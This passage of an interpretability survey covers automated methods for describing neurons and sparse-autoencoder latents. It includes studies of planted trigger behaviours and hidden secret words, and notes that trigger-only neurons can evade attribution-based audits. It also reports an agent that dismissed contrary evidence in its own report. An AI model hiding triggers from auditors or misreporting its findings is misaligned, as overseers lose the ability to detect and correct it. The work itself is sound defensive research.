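The corpus combines a large collection of chatbot conversations with text from the web, cut into excerpts of at most 95 tokens. Llama's neurons are gated, so the scan keeps separate top examples for strongly positive and strongly negative activations. The positive examples for this neuron include a notice telling shareholders that they "WILL BE ABLE TO OBTAIN" a document, a bug report with the status "NOTABUG", an Italian sentence containing "stabilito" (established) and a Russian one containing "наборов" (of sets). The four passages cover different subjects, but all contain the letters "ab", in the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet.

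The explainer sees 10 to 20 top examples with the strongly activating tokens marked. It writes many descriptions, and these five show how much they vary:

| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |
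| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

To score a description, the pipeline takes 25 passages that the explainer has not seen. Twenty are the neuron's top examples from a separate part of the corpus, and five are random. The scorer predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token, a procedure known as simulation. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

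r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²]

where p̄ and ā are the averages. With invented numbers for one short sentence, the calculation works like this:

| | The | lab | is | solid | and | stable | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "fragments with ab" | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "mentions of stability" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0.18 |

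The second description gets "stable" right by accident and fails on "lab" and "solid". Because r does not depend on scale, a description can score well without indicating how large the activations are.

### From GPT-2 to Llama 3.1

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this design in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those people wrote, and the method worked less well on larger models.

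Choi and colleagues improved on this mainly by generating many descriptions of each neuron and keeping the best. Scoring them all with a large general-purpose model would have been too slow, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict activations directly.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, write 50 descriptions for each sign of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns from selected outputs of another model or an earlier version of itself. The original explainer would have needed about 150 descriptions to match the best of 50 from the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version then wrote 25 descriptions for each sign of every neuron in Llama. A second round of distillation, into an explainer with only 8 billion weights, raised scores slightly further.

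On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert spent 3.6 minutes per neuron and wrote about three descriptions for each. At that rate, describing one activation sign (positive or negative) for every neuron would take about 27,500 hours.

The fine-tuned scorer may have been biased towards the explainer's descriptions, because it was trained on similar ones. When Choi and colleagues used an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer instead, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the human ones. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but the choice of scorer affected the averages far more than the choice between human and automated descriptions. The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 does not measure progress, because the scorer, the corpus and the model under study all changed.

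### Cheaper scoring for millions of latents

SAEs have made the number of units to describe much larger. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for latents, with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. They replaced simulation with easier tasks, on the grounds that a latent is nearly always zero and the main thing to predict is whether it activates at all:

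- **Detection:** the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent activates anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing:** the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the latent.
- **Embedding:** a small model turns the description and the passages into vectors. The score is high if activating passages lie closer to the description than other passages do.

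With 100 test passages per latent and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, scoring 100,000 latents costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 if the scorer's token probabilities are available and $18,700 if the scorer has to predict one token at a time. The leading closed models don't make these probabilities available. Embedding costs about $50.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60), detection (0.59) and embedding (0.32). Detection and fuzzing are therefore much more useful than simulation for the compute they require, while embedding is useful mainly for a rough first pass.

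They put the cost of writing descriptions for a million latents at $200. That looks low, because each latent's 40 examples contain 1,280 tokens, which alone would cost about $440 per million latents at the per-token price their scoring figures imply. Even so, writing a description costs much less than scoring it.

A description can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a corpus has 100 passages containing "stop", ten after "don't", ten after "won't" and 80 elsewhere. The description "the word stop" covers all 20 activating passages but is wrong about the other 80. "Stop after don't" produces no false positives but misses half of the activating passages. A test that mixes activating passages with random ones would barely penalise the broad description,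 because few random passages contain "stop".

Paulo and colleagues found that when the explainer saw only the examples that most strongly activated the latent, its descriptions were concise and good at ruling out passages that did not activate it, but often missed weaker activations. Examples from the whole range of activations gave broader descriptions. Some of these were too vague to be useful, but on average the broader descriptions scored higher across the whole range.

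The scan also limits what can be described. Paulo and colleagues scanned 10 million tokens in 256-token excerpts. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents never activated, so there were no activating examples to give the explainer. The share of inactive latents fell to 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data.

### Using activations to correct descriptions

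In these pipelines, the explainer gets no feedback on whether its description of a latent was right. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an AI agent to test and revise each description. The agent writes passages that should activate the latent and others that should not, including deliberately difficult cases, and measures the real activations. It then revises the description up to three times by default, stopping early if the description predicts at least 80% of the cases and the agent's confidence reaches 85%. This could catch errors like the one with "stop", but every latent needs several more calls to a language model.

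He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, pay for most of the testing once, during training. Their explainer receives the latent's direction as a vector inserted into its own residual stream, with no top examples. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The explainer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's existing descriptions, which another model wrote from top examples.
2. For each of a new set of latents, it writes several descriptions. Another language model writes texts to fit each description, and the target model processes them. A description's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
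3. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write the highest-scoring description and less likely to write a plausible one that scored clearly lower.
4. The improved explainer writes new descriptions, and steps 2 and 3 run once more.

He, Zhao and colleagues then measured how reliably texts written from a description trigger the latent. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, SAEExplainer scored 58.4%, compared with 33.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions by GPT-4o-mini. But Neuronpedia descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% and 55.7%, so using a better explainer on the same kind of top examples achieved most of the gain. SAEExplainer's lead over the best alternative was larger for one layer of Gemma 2 27B (53.6% against 44.4%).

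The default description of one Gemma 2 9B latent was about web development, and a text written from it produced no activation. SAEExplainer identified the programming language Dart, and a text based on its description reached 135.5, compared with a maximum of 80.6 in Neuronpedia's records. A good description can therefore lead to a stronger input than the corpus contains, without token-by-token search.

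However, the training rewards only the strongest activation, so it does little to make explanations cover a latent's weaker or less common triggers. Both the training and this test depend on triggering the latent with generated text, which favours SAEExplainer. He, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes extra computation, and they have tried it only with explainers that share the target model's architecture.

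### Collecting activations at frontier scale

Even the scan is difficult for the largest models. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. Goodfire wanted activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens to train an SAE, but the same forward passes could also supply top examples. Goodfire gives the speed of a naive approach as 100 tokens per second, and at that rate the job would take 347 days.

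The model is so large that eight GPUs have to share the computation in each layer. Processing a few texts at a time leaves much of the GPUs' capacity unused. Saving the activations also adds delay, because computation may have to pause while they are copied from GPU memory to ordinary memory and then to disk.

Inference servers, the programs that companies use to run models for many users at once, solve the first problem. They keep the GPUs busy by packing tokens from many texts into one batch and splitting long texts into chunks. Corpus scans run especially fast on these servers because the model only processes existing text, which it can do for all the tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate new text one token at a time.

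The same packing makes it harder to tell which activation belongs to which token. Goodfire modified an open-source server called SGLang to keep track of this and to save activations without stopping the model:

1. The GPU copies each batch of activations to a reserved area of its own memory, which is fast, and the model carries on.
2. A separate process moves the copy to the computer's main memory.
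3. Another process separates the batch into its original texts, labels every activation with its text and position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

With this system, eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten such groups could process the 3 billion tokens in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours. The compressed activations for a single layer took up 33 terabytes, or about 11 kilobytes per token.

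Goodfire recorded the residual stream after the eight GPUs had combined their results. Neuron activations are computed before that step, so a scan of neurons would have to record them on each GPU separately. Kimi K2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Most of its neurons would therefore process only a small part of the corpus, and finding good top examples for them would take a longer scan.

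### The cost that grows with every unit

The cost of describing N units is

total = scan + N × (writing + scoring)

One scan serves all the units, but each unit needs its own description written and scored. For Llama 3.1 8B, Choi and colleagues spent $15,951 on writing and $5,174 on scoring. The total of $21,125 for 458,752 neurons comes to $0.046 per neuron, excluding the scan. Scoring took 2,891 GPU-hours, at about $1.80 each. At that price, scanning 500 million tokens with a model the size of Pythia-12B would cost between $50 and $90, using the earlier estimates of 30 to 51 GPU-hours. Nearly all the money therefore goes on writing and scoring, and this cost grows with the number of neurons.

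Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) estimate in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* that describing a cross-layer transcoder, another relative of the SAE, costs $0.0235 per unit. GPT-5.2 writes one description from 40 top examples, and the smaller GPT-5 mini scores it. GPT-5 mini reads 22,650 tokens per unit, more than five times as many as GPT-5.2. Because the cost is proportional to the number of units, Chen et al. recommend first selecting the units that matter for the behaviour under study.

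The table applies the published prices to a model with as many units as Llama 3.1 8B has neurons.

| Method | Price per unit | Price for 458,752 units (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues: one description, detection, Llama 3.1 70B | $0.006 | $2,800 |
| Chen and colleagues: one description, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | $0.0235 | $10,800 |
| Choi and colleagues: 50 descriptions, simulation with a fine-tuned scorer | $0.046 | $21,100 |
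| Paulo and colleagues: simulation token by token, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring only | $2.19 | $1,000,000 |

Corpus search is much cheaper than optimisation, but the gap shrinks once the cost of writing descriptions is included. At $1.80 per GPU-hour, a 200-second EPO run costs about 10 cents, roughly twice what Choi and colleagues spent per neuron. But EPO returns only a set of texts, and describing them and testing the descriptions would cost extra.

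### What the scores measure

A score measures how well one scorer, given the description, can predict activations on one set of passages. In the Transluce pipeline, 20 of the 25 passages are top examples, so a description can score well even if it doesn't cover the neuron's moderate activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, and found neurons described as being about the Bible that also activated on text with no biblical content. Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest activations accounted for a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower activations often came from very different inputs. They studied image networks, but the polysemantic neurons in Pythia-12B are a reason to expect the same problem in text.

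Individual scores can also be hard to reproduce. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the scoring of latents from two models while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

The second variance is how much a single latent's score changes when the scoring is repeated. An ICC near 1 means the scores reflect stable differences between latents, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When only the random draw of example passages changed, the ICC was about zero for simulation and at most 0.18 for detection. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier. Across four corpora, the average detection score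 for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688.

Scores are therefore better suited to comparing large sets of descriptions than to deciding which description to trust. However, each corpus in this study had only 320,000 tokens, about a thirtieth as many as Paulo and colleagues scanned, and a larger corpus might give more repeatable results. A researcher who plans to rely on a particular description can check it by scoring it again on new passages.

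A good score also does not show that a neuron's effect on the model's output involves the described concept. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. The first checked whether a neuron activated on all the texts that referred to the described concept and on no others. The second changed the neuron's activation to see whether the model treated the concept differently. Even for the descriptions with the highest confidence, error rates were high, and changing the neurons' activations had little or no effect on how the model treated the concept.

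Conversely, a latent can have a clear effect on the output but no simple pattern in the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found one such latent in Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. They therefore added a score that measures whether a latent's description fits the text the model writes after the latent's activation is changed. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a poor score from a corpus pipeline is not a good reason to dismiss a latent.

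## Faster methods: reading weights, training explainers and selecting neurons

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid writing and scoring a separate description for every neuron. Some label neurons from their weights without running the model on any text. Others train one model that can explain any target they give it. A third group identifies the neurons that matter for a particular behaviour and studies only those.

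### Labelling neurons from their weights

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, labelled all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B in under ten seconds. The method relies on the fact that every layer reads from the same residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with one vector for each token in its vocabulary to decide which token comes next. If the model represents dogs in a similar direction in earlier layers, a neuron whose input weights point towards the output vector for "dog" should respond to text about dogs. Davies therefore treats the weights as if they were the final state of the residual stream:

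p = softmax(W_U w_up)

Here W_U is the matrix of output vectors, with 128,256 rows, and w_up is one of the two vectors that a gated neuron uses to read the residual stream. The result is a probability for every token, and the most probable token is the neuron's label. To find the neurons most specialised for a given token, Davies divides that token's probability by the average of the neuron's 100 highest probabilities.

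The calculation took less than 8 seconds on one RTX A5000 GPU. It needs about as much arithmetic as passing 30,000 tokens through the model, whereas a single EPO run for one neuron processes 921,600 tokens. Storing every probability at two bytes each would take about 118 gigabytes, but storing only the top 100 tokens for each neuron would take a few hundred megabytes.

Davies found that neuron 1,442 in layer 26 stood out for "dog", and its other top tokens included "puppy" and words for dogs in other languages. A neuron in the last layer stood out for "California", along with "Sacramento" and "LA". Davies then clamped these neurons, fixing their activation at a chosen value whatever the input. High values for the dog neuron raised the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" to over 0.9, and strongly negative values reduced it to zero.

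The California neuron had the opposite sign, so it took a strongly negative activation to make "California" almost certain after "I live in". A label can therefore identify the right topic without showing whether positive or negative activations promote it. Clamping also tests only a neuron's effect on the output, not whether text about dogs excites the dog neuron, which is the question activation maximisation is meant to answer. The label is a guess about what excites the neuron, and it doesn't account for the neuron's other input vector, w_gate, which can keep the activation near zero even when w_up matches the text.

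Mixed neurons are another problem. Suppose that the output vectors have only two dimensions, with "dog" at (2, 0), "puppy" at (1.5, 0.5) and "tax" at (0, 2). The formula then gives these probabilities for two invented neurons:

| Input weights | "dog" | "puppy" | "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 82% | 18% | 0.2% |
| (2, 1.9) | 36% | 34% | 30% |

Both neurons get the label "dog", although the second responds almost as strongly to "tax". A longer list of tokens would reveal this, but not which combinations of words excite the neuron. The softmax also produces a top token for any vector, even a random one, so a label is not evidence that a neuron has a clear role.

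The method works best for concepts that fit into one token, and Davies expects difficulty with phrases such as "social security". Less common concepts may not have their own neuron. A search for "Dumbledore" found a neuron for wizards in general, and clamping it made the chat version of Llama talk about wizards but not Dumbledore. Sherlock Holmes did have a dominant neuron. Davies suggests using the labels to decide where to apply methods that need more computation.

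### Describing a unit by its effect on the output

A unit's output weights show which tokens it makes more likely. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared two ways of using this information with the usual descriptions from top examples:

- **VocabProj** multiplies the vector that a unit adds to the residual stream by W_U, after the model's usual final rescaling. It lists the tokens that the unit promotes or suppresses most.
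- **TokenChange** runs the model on 32 short passages, then runs it again with the unit's activation clamped at a high value. It lists the tokens whose scores changed most on average.

GPT-4o mini turned each list into a description, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested in two ways. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, the model under study wrote three sets of text, each with a different unit amplified. A judge then had to choose the set that matched the description, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

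On 2,560 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, and those published by Choi and colleagues passed 89.8%. The output methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, passed 71.2% and 74% of the time. These figures overstate how well the output methods work, because a neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so even a useless description would pass about half the time. Latents are usually zero on both groups of sentences, and a tie counts as a failure, so pass rates for neurons and latents are not comparable.

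The order reversed on the output test. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, top examples scored 49.2%, VocabProj 56.5% and TokenChange 54.9%. The best combinations of top examples with output information reached about 66%. Units in feed-forward layers scored much lower, at most 45% to 50%.

The two kinds of evidence can also contribute different parts of an explanation. The top examples for one latent were about competition in business and finance, while the tokens it promoted were about war. Together, they suggest that the latent is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a sample of 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the input and output descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one description was a broader version of the other or the two covered different aspects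 of the same role.

On the input test, adding output information helped much less for neurons than for the Gemma latents. The best combination passed for 87.2% of neurons, 1.6 percentage points more than top examples alone, while the gain for the latents was about 10 points. Output information therefore adds little if the goal is only to find what excites a neuron.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that VocabProj takes 2.8 × 10^14 operations for all the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, about 140 times fewer than a scan of 3.2 million tokens. They estimate 9.9 × 10^13 operations for TokenChange, but that is only enough to process about 8,000 tokens. Each neuron needs its own clamped run of 1,024 tokens, so covering all 239,616 neurons would take about 245 million tokens, 77 times as many as the scan. TokenChange is therefore suited to a few neurons, not a whole model. None of these figures includes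 the computation needed to write the descriptions.

Output information can also help find inputs for "dead" latents, which no passage in a corpus has activated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each latent, they had a language model write 150 sentences from the latent's output-based descriptions and made 1,450 short sequences from the tokens that the two methods listed. About 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in feed-forward layers activated on at least one prompt.

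This is good evidence that many of these latents only looked dead because the corpus was small, but weaker evidence that the descriptions were right, since activation on any of about 1,600 prompts counted as a success. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the start-of-text marker. The vocabulary scan that Liu and colleagues ran on the same model uses inputs of this kind, so it could have found these cases for all latents at once.

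### Training a model to generate inputs

The methods so far produce a list of tokens or a description, not a text that excites the neuron. Researchers have also trained models to write such texts without a separate search for each target. This work began with activation inversion, in which a generator is trained to recover the text that produced a given activation vector. Sampling the generator several times gives texts with similar activations, and what they have in common suggests what information the activation contains.

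*InversionView* (2024) applied this approach to models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) extended it to models with up to 14 billion. Earlier generators received the activation as extra tokens placed before the text. *InverseScope* supplies it through "control layers" instead, and Luo and colleagues report that the generator then needs substantially fewer samples. Their method does not assume that the information in an activation is linear or sparse, and it also worked on kinds of input absent from the training data.

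*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) still uses the extra-token design. A small network called an adapter converts the activation into several vectors that the generator treats like token embeddings. Training changes only the adapter and a small set of weights added to the generator.

An activation inverter searches for texts that reproduce an entire activation vector, but a neuron responds to only one or two directions in that vector. Very different activations can therefore excite the same neuron equally, so an inverter does not directly show what excites a neuron.

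The generator that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained for Qwen3.6-27B can take any direction in the residual stream as its target. It receives the direction v through a change to its own residual stream r at one placeholder token:

r′ = r + ‖r‖ · v/‖v‖

The added vector always has the same length as r, so only the direction of v matters. Training then has two stages:

1. The generator learns from 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Half pair an activation with the text that produced it, and half pair a latent's weights with one of its top examples.
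2. In each of 300 steps, the generator writes eight texts for each of 2,048 directions. The original model, with its weights frozen, processes the texts, and training rewards those whose activations align best with the direction.

The second stage alone produces about 4.9 million texts. The top examples for the first stage came from a scan of a billion tokens, so the generator does not fully replace corpus search. The 10-million-token search the generator beat was also much smaller than the scan behind its training data.

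Once trained, the generator writes 64 texts for a target in 3.35 seconds on one H200 GPU, compared with 274.5 seconds for a GCG run and 932 for EPO. Assuming training took 1,000 GPU-hours, the generator would save time over EPO after about 3,900 targets and over GCG after about 13,300. Compute time still grows with the number of targets, but much more slowly. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, generation would take about 122 GPU-hours, compared with 34,000 for EPO.

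De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the method on planted behaviours with known triggers. They added small adapters to the model, each of which made it produce certain words after a trigger. Like an ungated neuron, each adapter reads from the residual stream with one vector and changes it along another. When the generator was given the reading vector, 69% of its texts contained a trigger word such as "Norway" or "violin", compared with 49% of the passages from a corpus search. These figures use whichever sign of the vector gave the better result. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the generator never produced it, and corpus search found it 5% of the time.

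The generator also fails on some latents. For 6.5% of those tested, none of its 64 texts produced an activation above the threshold. It failed on 29% of latents related to lists and tables, but on only 0.1% of those related to topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that for some latents the direction alone does not contain enough information about the context that activates them. Ordinary language models that saw corpus examples could write texts that activated such latents, which supports this explanation.

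The generated texts also cover too little of what activates a latent. Descriptions based on them identified only 38% of new activating passages, against 71% for descriptions based on corpus examples, though they were better at ruling out passages that did not activate the latent. The training objective rewards the single best match and does not reward variety. Choosing more varied texts afterwards did not close the gap.

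### Training a model to write explanations

An explainer can instead learn to turn a target's vector directly into a description. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to do this for latents of Llama 3.1 8B, using descriptions from Neuronpedia as examples. They tested the explainers on 1,550 new latents and on full activation vectors, a kind of input not used in training.

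In the table, agreement is a language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how closely the new descriptions match Neuronpedia's. The simulation score is the correlation Choi and colleagues used, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Agreement on latents | Simulation score on full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
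| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training latent | 58.5 | 38.9 |

For alignment, Li and colleagues first trained a conversion from the small model's activations to those of the 70B model. Without this step, the 70B model was the worst of the trained explainers. On full activations, both it and Qwen3-8B did worse than copying the description of the most similar latent.

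Li and colleagues describe the advantage of the Llama 8B models as privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own internals better than another model can. The results for Llama 3 8B suggest that the advantage may instead depend on whether the explainer already represents information in the same directions as the target. Llama 3 8B is not the target model, but it did equally well, and its activations on the same text have a similarity of 97% to the target's, compared with about 0.1% for Qwen3-8B.

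A suitable explainer also needs fewer examples. When trained on 1,024 latents per layer, 0.8% of the full training set, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final agreement score, while Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its own. Over 31 layers, this smaller set contains about 32,000 descriptions, which would cost about $1,500 to produce at the $0.046 per unit that Choi and colleagues spent.

Many of the apparent errors came from the reference descriptions. Li and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the explainer had an agreement score of zero, and attributed 43.5% to wrong or ambiguous reference descriptions and 11% to the judge. Another 18% involved latents that almost never activate, and about 27% were clear mistakes by the explainer. In one case, Neuronpedia described a latent as responding to technical terms, while the explainer correctly identified contrasts such as "rather than".

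Results were worse when the target was Gemma 2 9B. The best explainer was the model's instruction-tuned version, with an agreement score of 57.1, while the base model scored 43.5. In early experiments, explainers also performed poorly on features from outside the residual stream. This leaves some doubt about whether they would work on neurons. A neuron's input weights multiply the residual stream, but a gated neuron has two input weight vectors, and none of these scores come from neurons.

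### Answering questions about activations

Activation oracles are a more general kind of explainer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain-language questions about activations, such as whether the text that produced them was positive or what secret word a model was hiding. The training set had about a million examples, made up of questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no classification questions, and requests for the words before or after those whose activations the oracle received.

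Training an oracle took 10 hours of H100 time for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours of H200 time for Llama 3.3 70B. Ten hours is long enough for only 180 EPO runs of 200 seconds, so training an oracle takes little GPU time compared with optimising texts for a whole model. It is unclear whether an oracle can explain neurons. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding SAE latents to the training tasks, but the results were mixed and they left the latents out.

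Each oracle was trained on one model, and Karvonen and colleagues then used it on fine-tuned versions of that model without further training. Twenty fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Another test used questions about invented people, whose details the fine-tuned models had learned but the prompts did not contain. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, against 5% for untrained ones, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

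An explainer can work on a fine-tuned version of its model, though not very reliably. Researchers have less reason to expect this with a separately trained model, whose activations may share no directions with the original's. Qwen3-8B could describe latents of Llama 3.1 8B only because Li and colleagues had trained it on that model. For a new model family, researchers would have to train the explainer again, or at least train a conversion between the two models' activations.

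Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly, and these errors are hard to notice because the oracles were never trained to express uncertainty and will answer even when they have little information. An oracle can also succeed by reconstructing the original text and answering from that alone, a problem that *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised about earlier models of this type. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes better conversational data, inputs from several layers and a stronger injected signal, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better self-supervised training task.

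A neuron has no original text to reconstruct, but an oracle could still give a plausible and wrong description of it. A generated input is easier to check than a description, because a single forward pass shows whether the input excites the neuron.

### Choosing neurons by attribution

Researchers often want to understand one behaviour rather than a whole model. In that case, they can find the neurons that contribute to it before generating any explanations. The most direct test, activation patching, replaces a neuron's activation with the value it has on a different prompt and measures how the output changes. This needs a separate forward pass for every neuron.

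Attribution estimates all these effects together from a gradient. Suppose that m measures the behaviour, for instance the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" after "The keys". The comparison prompt is "The key". A simple attribution for neuron i is

A_i = (a_i − a′_i) · ∂m/∂a_i

where a_i and a′_i are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and the gradient is the rate at which m changes with the activation. Here are three invented neurons:

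| Neuron | Activation on "The keys" | Activation on "The key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

Neuron B is the most active, but its activation does not differ between the prompts, so it cannot explain why the model assigns a higher probability to "are" in one case and "is" in the other. Neuron A contributes most to the difference.

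For 100 pairs of 20-token prompts, attribution takes about as much computation as processing 8,000 tokens, however many neurons the model has. Patching each of the 239,616 neurons in Gemma 2 2B would take as much as processing about 480 million tokens. A researcher can use attribution to shortlist neurons and patch only those, much as GCG shortlists tokens before testing them.

Optimisation for 200 selected neurons, with three 80-second runs each, would take about 13 GPU-hours. Doing the same for every neuron in Gemma 2 2B would take about 16,000 GPU-hours. With the GCG settings of Cardoso and colleagues, the 600 runs for the selected neurons would process at most 58 million candidate tokens, about a ninth of the tokens in a 500-million-token corpus scan. Selecting neurons first therefore makes optimisation practical even for a small research group, while training a faster search alone may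 not.

*InversionView* reaches a similar conclusion about scale. Its largest case study covered only a small set of important attention heads in GPT-2 XL, and the paper predicts that work on bigger models will depend on narrowing a behaviour down to a manageable number of components.

### Using agents to find a unit for a concept

A researcher may start with a concept instead of a prompt and want to know which unit represents it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this search. In each of 20 tasks, an agent had to find the best latent for a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, among the 131,072 latents in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Before choosing, the agent could write texts, see which latents they activated and measure particular candidates.

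Tan and colleagues compared each chosen latent with a reference latent selected by experts. The rank score measures how strongly the chosen latent activates on the concept relative to the others in the dictionary. It is 100 if the chosen latent's average rank equals the reference's, and about 4 if the reference averages third place and the agent's choice averages 147th. The selectivity score measures how well the latent's activations separate texts about the concept from control texts. The steering score measures how much amplifying the latent makes the model express the concept.

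| | Expert reference | Best agent on each measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |

Kimi K3 had the best average over the three measures, 65.8, compared with 85.6 for the experts. It wrote 39 texts per task and tested 32 candidates, so the search needed very little computation from the target model. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about three times as many texts and did worse overall.

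The agents sometimes designed good tests but misread the results. For Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 chose a latent with an activation of 3.81 on its Portuguese example and a higher 4.50 on the English translation. For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a latent that also reached 70.25 on a medical history without symptoms, and it dismissed this result in its report.

In another task, Claude Opus 5 used the same kind of evidence well. A candidate latent for the concept "cat" reached 32.92 on sentences about cats, but also 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter". The agent concluded that the latent responded to the letters "cat" and rejected it. A search that only maximised activation might have returned "Copycat killer" as the latent's strongest activating text, which would be correct but would not help someone looking for the concept.

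GPT-5.6 Sol found a latent that separated Portuguese perfectly from the controls, but its rank score was only 4 because many other latents activated more strongly on the same text. Amplifying it still made the model write Portuguese slightly more reliably than amplifying the experts' chosen latent did. So the experts' choice is not the only good answer, and a low rank score does not necessarily mean that a latent is useless.

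### What selection can miss

Attribution can miss redundant neurons. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 5, and their joint contribution to the output is their sum, capped at 5. Their sum is 10, so a slight change to either activation has no effect, and both gradients are zero. Removing both neurons reduces their contribution from 5 to 0, but removing only one has no effect, so patching neurons one at a time would miss them too. Patching groups of neurons could reveal them, but there are far too many groups to try them all.

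A shortlist can also leave out many weak contributors that matter in total. If 200 neurons have an attribution of 0.05 each and another 2,000 have 0.01 each, a shortlist of only the first 200 omits the larger group, whose total attribution is twice as large. One check is to patch every neuron outside the shortlist at once. If the behaviour changes a lot, the shortlist is incomplete.

Which neurons are selected also depends on the prompts. A neuron that responds only to a secret trigger phrase will look unimportant on any set of prompts that lacks the phrase, and an agent looking for a named concept has no reason to test the phrase. An auditor who does not know what to look for still needs to search the whole model, for example by reading every neuron's weights or scanning a corpus.

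## Comparisons between separately trained models

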